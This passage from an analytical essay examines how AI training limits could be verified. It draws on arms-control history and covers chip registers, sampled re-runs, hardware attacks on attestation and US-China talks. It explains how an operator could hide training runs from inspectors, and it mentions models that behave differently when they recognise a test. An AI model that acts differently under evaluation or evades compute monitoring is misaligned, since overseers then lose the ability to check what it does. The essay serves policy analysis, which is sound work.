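Iraq also shows the danger of trusting such evidence too readily. Outsiders had missed its nuclear programme before 1991, and a decade later they wrongly believed it had been revived. In 2001 and 2002, American analysts learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and most US intelligence agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges. An informant known as Curveball described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. IAEA inspectors returned in November 2002 and reported the following March that the tubes were more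 likely for rockets, as Iraq claimed. After the invasion, American investigators found no revived nuclear programme and no mobile weapons laboratories, and Curveball later admitted that he had lied.

The inspectors' access to Iraq in 2002 was valuable because they could test a tip on the spot. Scher would give an international body power to search properties and computers, perhaps with the approval of a judge whom the host country accepts. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Governments may hesitate to make an accusation that could be wrong or expose a secret source. An AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections would probably need a few routine ones each year, so that requesting one did not amount to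 an accusation.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It likens attempting an unapproved training run while inspectors can question staff and examine hardware to trying to take off from a runway without the control tower noticing. The comparison suits a declared data centre with inspectors inside, but not a hidden site that inspectors don't know exists.

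Research without a large training run is even harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea works at full scale usually takes more chips, so it is easier to detect. But if an agreement also bans the early experiments, inspectors will depend almost entirely on people and documents to find them.

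### Estimates of what would stay hidden

The most specific public estimate of 2026 comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its Plan A imagines a monitored agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay by a contributor to the plan, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments could trace many of the others through the chipmakers' customer records. Rodriguez and Cox similarly say the plan relies on about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power being in large data centres that states could declare.

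These figures are shares of the world's chips, not the chance of finding a particular secret project. That chance could be low even if inspectors had located nearly everything else. The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 is about 300,000, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if one party held them all and could use them together.

The essay also wrongly infers from the figure of 98.5 per cent for all chips that the United States could be confident of locating at least 98.5 per cent of China's. Epoch AI says its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the missing 300,000 were all in China, they would be about 15 per cent of its stock. A rival would care much more about that percentage than about the global one.

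Whether 300,000 hidden chips would ruin an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. The AI Futures Project wants to keep any secret project from overtaking the monitored ones, which would have about 65 times as much hardware. It calculates that a project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That forecast depends on how fast the secret project could improve its methods, which nobody can measure from outside. Even so, the monitored projects' large lead offers some protection if the danger comes from falling behind, but much less if a single model above the limit is dangerous in itself, because their extra chips would not make that model safer.

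## Checking use without exposing secrets

Inspectors with a complete register of a country's AI chips would know how much computing the owners could do, but not what they used the chips for. The same problem arises with other equipment that inspectors count. A power company keeps fuel in a reactor for several years, whereas a state that wants plutonium for weapons removes it much sooner, so inspectors can't determine a reactor's purpose just by knowing it exists. A chemical plant can make pesticide one month and nerve agent the next. Someone has to look inside to find out how the equipment is being used, but an owner who is not cheating may still have good reasons to refuse.

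### When a deal is possible

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most failures to limit weapons happen because states refuse inspections that would show a rival things it could use against them. In their view, fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

In their model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can respond by attacking or by arming too. In each period, B may pay a cost *c* to try for a new weapon. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and everybody then knows about it. If it fails, A still detects it with probability *τ*, which rises as B opens up to monitoring. Let *S* be what the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict, all of which A could offer B as a reward for restraint. Let *G* be B's gain from a successful attempt, compared with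 being caught and punished. B will keep the agreement if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *c*,

where *δ*, slightly below 1, discounts the next period. The left side is the reward that B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

With *δ* = 1, *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10 and *c* = 1, A must detect at least a third of failed attempts if *G* is 50, and almost nine tenths if *G* is 100. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement. If A can meet it with satellites and spies alone, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors.

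When verification requires B to let A in, A may learn how to attack B's bases or where its other forces are weak. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, so monitoring must stay below that level. A deal with inspectors is therefore possible only if some level of transparency is both enough to satisfy A and safe for B.

The model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and however slow A's response. A would be no worse off militarily than without an agreement, and both sides would save money. Reducing what monitoring reveals can therefore help negotiators more than improving detection.

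Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq after 1990, in the great powers' talks between the world wars, and in the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. In the interwar talks, France demanded inspections to confirm that Germany remained weak, and Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear of espionage was not its only motive.

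Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. Monitors in the model never raise a false alarm, but an ordinary training run could easily look suspicious. Arming in the model is also purely a cost, so restraint saves money, whereas companies train large AI models because they expect to profit from them. A limit on training would sacrifice some of that profit, which makes *S* smaller and could make it negative. If *S* were negative, even monitoring that revealed no secrets would not produce a deal.

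### Inspecting ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a large-scale attempt to check use when the inputs are not scarce. Thousands of plants handle chemicals that could contribute to a weapon. The convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends for weapons, so a state may use chlorine to treat water but not to make a bomb. The negotiators sorted chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors.

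| Chemicals | Examples | Annual quantity a plant must declare | Annual quantity that opens it to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard | Almost any, though research laboratories may make up to 100 g | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
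| Schedule 3, with large commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay up to four days. The last two groups get five days' notice, and inspectors normally stay one day. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of scheduled chemicals that shouldn't be there, especially those in Schedule 1.

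The convention protects secrets through managed access. A plant's operators may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, but they must then make a reasonable effort to show by other means that the remaining rooms contain nothing forbidden. The inspectors' chemical analyser can also run in a blinded mode that compares a sample with the OPCW's library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. This lets inspectors check that a vat of pesticide contains no nerve agent without learning the pesticide's recipe.

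Only a small share of plants is inspected each year. In 2019, before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections. About 170 were in the last group, which had more than 4,000 plants open to inspection. At that rate, the average plant in the group would be inspected less than once in 20 years. The convention also caps routine visits to the last two groups combined. Each country can receive three visits a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in those groups, up to 20 visits in total. In a country with 1,000 such sites, inspectors can therefore visit only 2 per cent of them a year.

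The worst failures have involved chemicals that a state did not declare or that the schedules did not list. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining in 2013, and other countries removed and destroyed them. In 2017, however, an aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. They also attributed several attacks with chlorine, an unscheduled chemical, to Syrian forces. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of Soviet-designed nerve agent that the members added to Schedule 1 only after the attack. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Months before the attack, Russia had announced that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons.

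States can therefore verify some limits without a scarce input, but scarcity lets them verify more. Inspectors have some basis for estimating how much undeclared nuclear material a state could hold, but very little for estimating undeclared stocks of chemicals that hundreds of firms make. As a result, the convention deters large programmes in declared plants but does not cap how much a determined government could produce. It also relies on inspectors being able to recognise forbidden chemicals. They can identify sarin by testing a sample, but they cannot identify a forbidden training run in the same way by examining AI chips.

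### What inspectors must learn about a cluster

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors have to know whether a cluster is training a model or serving one to users, and how large any training run is. In training, all the chips adjust the same set of parameters, so they exchange data across the whole cluster at regular intervals. In serving, small groups of chips answer different users, and the load often rises and falls with the working day. This difference has been fading with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, software scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the parameters. The chips spend much of such a run writing answers, which looks like serving users.

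The size of a conventional run follows approximately from two numbers:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Training a model takes about 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Each parameter requires about six operations per token, two to process the text and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers often keep *N* and *D* secret, so inspectors need another way to confirm the total.

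Inspectors could account for computation as they do for plutonium, by comparing the work declared for a cluster with the work it could have done. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed can complete about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors can measure that total only to within 5 per cent, they could miss 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than enough for a run that some proposals would ban.

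The operator can also lie about efficiency. Suppose 10,000 H100s finish a permitted job in 75 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, but the operator claims it took 100 days at 30 per cent. The remaining 25 days are enough for a secret run of about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast the job should have run, which is hard to estimate for unfamiliar software.

### Re-running samples of the work

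Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, describes an early detailed scheme for checking training runs.

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, including the code, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the parameters.
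3. Inspectors take fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which declared run produced each one.
4. Inspectors start from one snapshot, repeat a short segment of the training and check that they arrive at the next.

Shavit also relies on tracking the chip supply, because otherwise a cheater could use chips that nobody samples.

Random sampling makes this practical. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 50, inspectors who re-run 60 have about a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one false segment. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to repeat 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy about 170 H100s for 100 days. But if only one segment is false, such as one where the developer swapped in parameters from a secret run, inspectors who re-run 60 have only a 6 per cent chance of choosing it.

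When inspectors re-run part of a computation, the results rarely match the original exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Inspectors have to accept small differences, but not differences large enough to hide cheating. Baker and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved, which is how to recognise code or data that a developer designed to fool a partial re-run.

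Re-running also requires the model, data and code, which the developer wants to protect. The inspectors would therefore work on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have examined and can physically guard, and would take away only the result. Nobody has yet shown that rival governments would both trust such a cluster.

### Six ways to check, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues outline the most complete set of options, drawing on published research and interviews with 18 experts. They consider clusters that use thousands of chips for several months. The table shows how ready each of their six verification layers is.

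| Layer | What it would do | Stated readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Make chips keep a log for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common; full verification poses unsolved problems | One side may not trust the other's chips |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; engineers still have to identify or design suitable taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
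| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work adds up, with sampled re-runs | Could fit existing chips; methods of analysis remain unsolved | Needs trusted clusters and many new sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Ready to implement | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
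| National intelligence | Collect evidence through spies, hacking and intercepts | Already in use for other purposes | Third parties can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually build each layer well enough to verify compliance by itself. Until research makes substantial progress, though, they expect that cheaters will probably be able to get around the three technical layers. They describe the paper as an early working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed.

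The value of six layers also depends on how independent they are. If each independently missed 30 per cent of violations, all six together would miss fewer than one in 1,000. But a secret site with old, unregistered chips and no devices attached could escape all three technical layers. Even if the other three were fully independent of one another, they would miss 2.7 per cent of such sites, and full independence is unlikely where one government controls all the staff.

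Chip security features must withstand stronger attacks under a treaty than in ordinary business, because the party that might cheat has the chip in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered the secret keys the processor uses to certify its software, and could then forge evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. An intelligence service could spend far more on such an attack. Network taps and sensors avoid some of this danger because both sides can design and examine them, but someone still has to guard them after installation.

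Inspectors could also work inside a laboratory. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees while a model is being trained. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI to the public, though China gives no outside evaluator ongoing access to a laboratory. Both arrangements are domestic, but a foreign inspector with an employee's access would learn almost everything that Coe and Vaynman's state B wants to hide.

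Progress since then has been hard to measure. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues sort the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They judge that the methods still vary in maturity and that practical arrangements would require further research and testing.

### How much a monitor can infer

Better instruments can also make the security problem worse. Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks begins with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections could provide reassurance, but they could also be used for espionage. Both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not scientific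 calculations, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow it to be monitored. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. The agreement would provide warning without limiting the size of runs. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a leader that expected this would gain by hiding its progress.

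Even this modest agreement could reveal a lot. A series of reports on total chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures could show how reliable a country's computing is in a crisis. An analyst could combine this data with satellite images, hiring records and publications to work out when a new model was due. AI systems make such analysis easier, and Daley points out that the rival can store the data and study it again later with better systems. A government that agrees to share data must therefore consider what a future system might find in it.

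Daley's remedy is to make the compliance signal separable from the secret, a property he calls filterability. The inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they are not supposed to see would not be enough. He regards it as conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for large clusters against a determined state.

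Part of his argument depends on how much data the monitors report. A power meter that records one reading per second produces about 31.5 million readings a year, and a good analyst could use them to reconstruct a site's working pattern. If 50 sites each reported once a month whether all their runs had been legal, the rival would receive only 600 yes-or-no answers a year. Future AI could learn little from those answers that today's analysts could not. The difficult part is convincing the rival that the answers are true without showing it the readings.

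A developer can compute a cryptographic hash of a training record. The hash is a short number that changes if the record changes, but nobody can reconstruct the record from it. If the developer hands over a hash when training begins and adds new ones as it proceeds, it can't alter the record later without creating a mismatch with the hashes. The developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a checker that a statement about hidden data is true, such as that a run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without revealing anything else.

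For the largest models, such proofs still take far more computing than the training itself. Re-running samples inside a trusted cluster takes less computing and can substitute for the proofs, since the cluster can also release a single verdict. The blinded analyser that chemical inspectors use serves much the same purpose with simpler technology.

Cryptography is so promising because, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, it raises the amount of transparency that is safe. But it can only protect and check the information that goes into it. A perfect proof about a declared run gives no information about a hidden cluster, and the engineers who install the sensors will still learn where the site is and how its owner guards it. Both sides also have to trust the hardware, since the inspected state will worry that a monitoring device contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspecting state that its rival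 has tampered with the device.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

By late November 2026 the two governments had publicly agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not announced any agreement to count chips, limit training or admit inspectors.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the dialogue and said Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threatened national security. The American trade representative said the talks did not include controls on AI chips or the machines that make them, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi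 Summit*. The dialogue therefore did not initially cover the inputs that a verification regime would most need to monitor.

After the leaders met in Washington later that week, the White House published a fact sheet. In it, the White House promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The fact sheet did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, in the state-owned China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), describes the same two commitments. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

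Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes Bessent as adding in a November speech that the two sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said on 20 November they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extended a principle from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

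Two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had asked for more in September, according to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wanted only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

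These commitments and proposals require very little transparency, which probably helps explain why they are acceptable. The incident channel works only if a government chooses to report its own accident. Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing military hotline during the balloon crisis of February 2023, so a new line doesn't guarantee an answer. The rule on human involvement is almost impossible to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can contain the same chips as one that doesn't, and the difference may be a few lines of secret code.

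Neither government appears ready for more. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. Three days later Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that would restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He said afterwards that he and Xi both favoured minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Beijing objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up.

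American specialists disagree about whether to press for limits in the US-China dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the dialogue to lead to some constraints on both countries. The essay objects that this would treat the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. According to China Daily, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejected the arms-control approach for now, because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

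At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build secure environments that can contain them. Such exchanges wouldn't require either side to open a data centre. They could also prepare for later verification, since two governments that can't agree on how to test a model are unlikely to agree on what an inspector has found. In the late 1980s, governments prepared for chemical weapons verification by holding trial inspections at working plants before they finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US and China could run similar trials on a small cluster of older chips, so that each side's engineers could attack the monitoring equipment before either government had to rely on it.

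## Judging when an input is no longer a bottleneck

A limit on a scarce input works only while the input stays scarce. The ceiling that it puts on the number of forbidden weapons can fail in three ways:

- More producers appear. Factories that nobody monitors add to the hidden stock.
- Somebody finds a substitute route. A weapon made without the input is outside the count altogether.
- Each weapon needs less of the input. A hidden stock that was once harmless then becomes enough.

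The United States faced versions of all three when it tried to keep supercomputers from its rivals. It was denying access rather than verifying limits, but both depend on knowing whether a machine is still worth controlling.

### A threshold that doubled every year

In the early 1980s there were few supercomputers, and American and Japanese firms made nearly all of them. From 1984 the two governments coordinated supercomputer sales, at first by keeping a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure officials calculated from a computer's hardware. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the threshold changed. The table shows the level above which a sale to a country such as China or Russia generally needed an American licence.

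| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the speed of what the government had called a supercomputer in 1994.

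### Which machines could governments still control?

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments sponsored a study of where to set the threshold for controlling computers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that the controls made sense only if important military problems required such computers, hostile countries were capable of using them, and the computers had features that made control possible.

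The researchers used these premises to set a range for the threshold. The lower end was the performance of the most powerful computer that nobody could control, since a lower threshold would be unenforceable. The upper end was the performance needed for the least demanding military application above that line, since a higher threshold would leave computers capable of that application uncontrolled. If uncontrollable computers ever became good enough for every such application, no threshold would be worth having.

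In mid-1995, the lower end of the range in which a threshold could be set was estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). One group of military applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, so there was still room for a threshold below them. But the lower end was expected to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The applications' computing requirements were also falling, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a problem of a fixed size, and that requirement never rises again.

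Goodman and colleagues looked at six traits to decide which machines were uncontrollable. The last column of the table applies these traits to today's AI chips.

| Trait | Why it makes control harder | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small size | The machine is easy to move and needs no special building | One person can carry several |
| Age | Owners resell old machines and vendors lose track of them | Older chips are reaching the resale market |
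| Easy expansion | Buyers can add processors without the vendor's help | Owners can link servers, though large clusters take expertise |
| Number sold | Vendors thought they could track between 200 and several thousand | Millions |
| Sales through dealers | No single company sees the whole route to the user | Server makers and resellers handle many sales |
| Low entry price | Below about $500,000, university and company departments could buy | Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025 |

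By these tests, an AI chip is at least as hard to control as a 1995 workstation. A limit on AI chips is more promising than this comparison suggests, but only because a violator needs thousands of them and a few companies own most of the stock. If a violator needed only a few dozen, the 1995 conclusion about workstations would apply fully to AI chips.

The government relaxed its controls in 1996, relying partly on this study. *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the study lacked evidence for calling the machines uncontrollable and had not assessed how hostile countries might use them. The number of export licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. But new producers had not ended the scarcity, since GAO found no sign that countries such as China could buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other foreign suppliers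 without restriction.

### How clusters replaced large machines

The substitute was the cluster, a group of ordinary computers joined by a network and running software that divides the work. Goodman and colleagues knew about clusters but mostly left them out of their threshold. The networks were ten to a hundred times worse, in speed or delay, than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters of up to about 16 workstations did well on jobs that split into independent parts, such as analysing images, but badly on weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange results. But the researchers warned that networked machines were improving fast and said the government should study them.

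Five years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licensing threshold was 28,000. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS and didn't need a licence. By simple addition, about twenty of these processors would reach 70,000.

Restrictions had encouraged this approach. India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 under safeguards that denied other scientists access to it. Indian institutes then built their own parallel machines from commercial processors. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 machines from one family, the Param, including some abroad.

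A cluster was still less useful than its rating implied. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that building one was easier than running it, because operators without a vendor's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The MTOPS rating also left out memory speed and the connections between processors, where clusters were weak. GAO was right that the controls could no longer keep large amounts of computing from a rival, but it had less evidence on how many military problems a rival could solve with a cluster. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 sequel to the Stanford study, could not establish which countries could use such computers productively for which applications.

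The way officials chose the threshold in 2000 made this worse. They looked at what the industry expected to sell in the next few months, found an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS, and set the limit at 28,000. The president's report to Congress discussed 22 military applications, although the government's study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The threshold therefore followed the market and no longer reflected the danger. When the limit rose to 190,000, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) still called for more thorough analysis.

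Abandoning the controls proved difficult too. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending them because no meaningful standard was left, but a 1998 law required them. In 2003 the House of Representatives refused by 217 votes to 207 to repeal it. In early 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, some on machines too slow to need a licence any more. Having to monitor an obsolete control point leaves inspectors less time to monitor useful ones.

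### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

Uranium enrichment also moved from huge installations to small ones, but nuclear safeguards survived the change. During the Second World War the United States built a gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in a U-shaped building half a mile long. Pumps forced uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed slightly faster. At best, one stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by

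√(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043,

where 349 and 352 are the masses of the two kinds of molecule. Going from natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 means multiplying that ratio about 1,250 times. The minimum number of stages is therefore ln 1,250 / ln 1.0043, or nearly 1,700.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. If each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.3, which is reasonable for an early machine, enriching natural uranium to weapons grade takes a minimum of about 27 stages. Practical plants need more than the minimum, whether they use centrifuges or gaseous diffusion, and each centrifuge stage contains many machines. But centrifuges use a twentieth of the electricity or less that diffusion needs for the same separation, and a centrifuge plant that can supply one bomb a year fits in an ordinary industrial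 building.

Centrifuge parts are also easier to obtain than a diffusion plant. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took home centrifuge designs from his job at a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It ordered many of Libya's parts from ordinary engineering firms, including a Malaysian factory that said it thought it was supplying the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship, the BBC China, and found crates of these parts bound for Libya.

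Some inputs stayed scarce despite the network. Libya received large numbers of casings and fittings for its advanced centrifuges but almost none of the rotors, which are the hardest part to make. Working centrifuges would also still have needed uranium. Centrifuges, like Iraq's electromagnets, change how a state enriches uranium, but a bomb still takes roughly the same amount of uranium-235.

A treaty that limited only diffusion plants would have been of little use by the 1980s, whereas one that accounts for enriched uranium can still work if the enrichment method changes. Someone choosing a control point should ask why the capability needs the input. The need will probably last if it comes from physics, but engineers may remove it if it comes from current methods. Machines further up the supply chain are still worth watching because they are easier to find and give earlier warning, but regulators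 should expect to replace them on the control list.

In AI, a particular lithography machine or chip design resembles the diffusion plant, and computing power is closer to the enriched uranium. The analogy is imperfect because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, whereas the computing power needed for a dangerous model has no known minimum and has been falling fast.

### How fast the need for compute falls

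Estimates of this decline range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the training compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025 and uses scores on a collection of tests. Scher looked for the models that matched an earlier score with the least training compute. The median of his estimates was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold.

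Scher called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. His measure includes gains from post-training and better data, which a state trying to reproduce an existing model would also use. But it also includes gains from preparing models for the tests, and it may leave out compute that a larger model used to produce the training data. The right figure for a would-be violator is probably between threefold and sixtyfold.

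The difference matters a great deal for a treaty. Suppose that a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, which is 290,000 H100s for 100 days. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, it reaches a hundredth of that, or 2,900 H100s, after

*t* = ln 100 / ln *r* years.

The last column of the table shows when the site would need less than 10 MW, the size below which satellites may miss it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 2,900 H100s are enough | Years until the site needs under 10 MW |
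|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |

These calculations assume that a past average will continue and will apply to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that much of the measured gain came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Progress for small models had been far slower than researchers had assumed, so a violator with a small cluster may gain less than the averages imply. The past rates also come from years in which companies spent billions of dollars on experiments, and an agreement that limited their chips would probably slow the discovery of better methods.

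Better chips also make compute less of a bottleneck by lowering its price. A register that counts in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, but not for this fall in price. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing a buyer gets per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of reproducing a model 3.9-fold a year. The cost would fall to a hundredth in 3.4 years, compared with 4.2 years from algorithmic gains alone.

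### Training across distant sites

Clusters of workstations were weak because their networks were slow, and the same problem has so far kept most large training runs in a few places. A full update to a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, their chips are idle about 94 per cent of the time.

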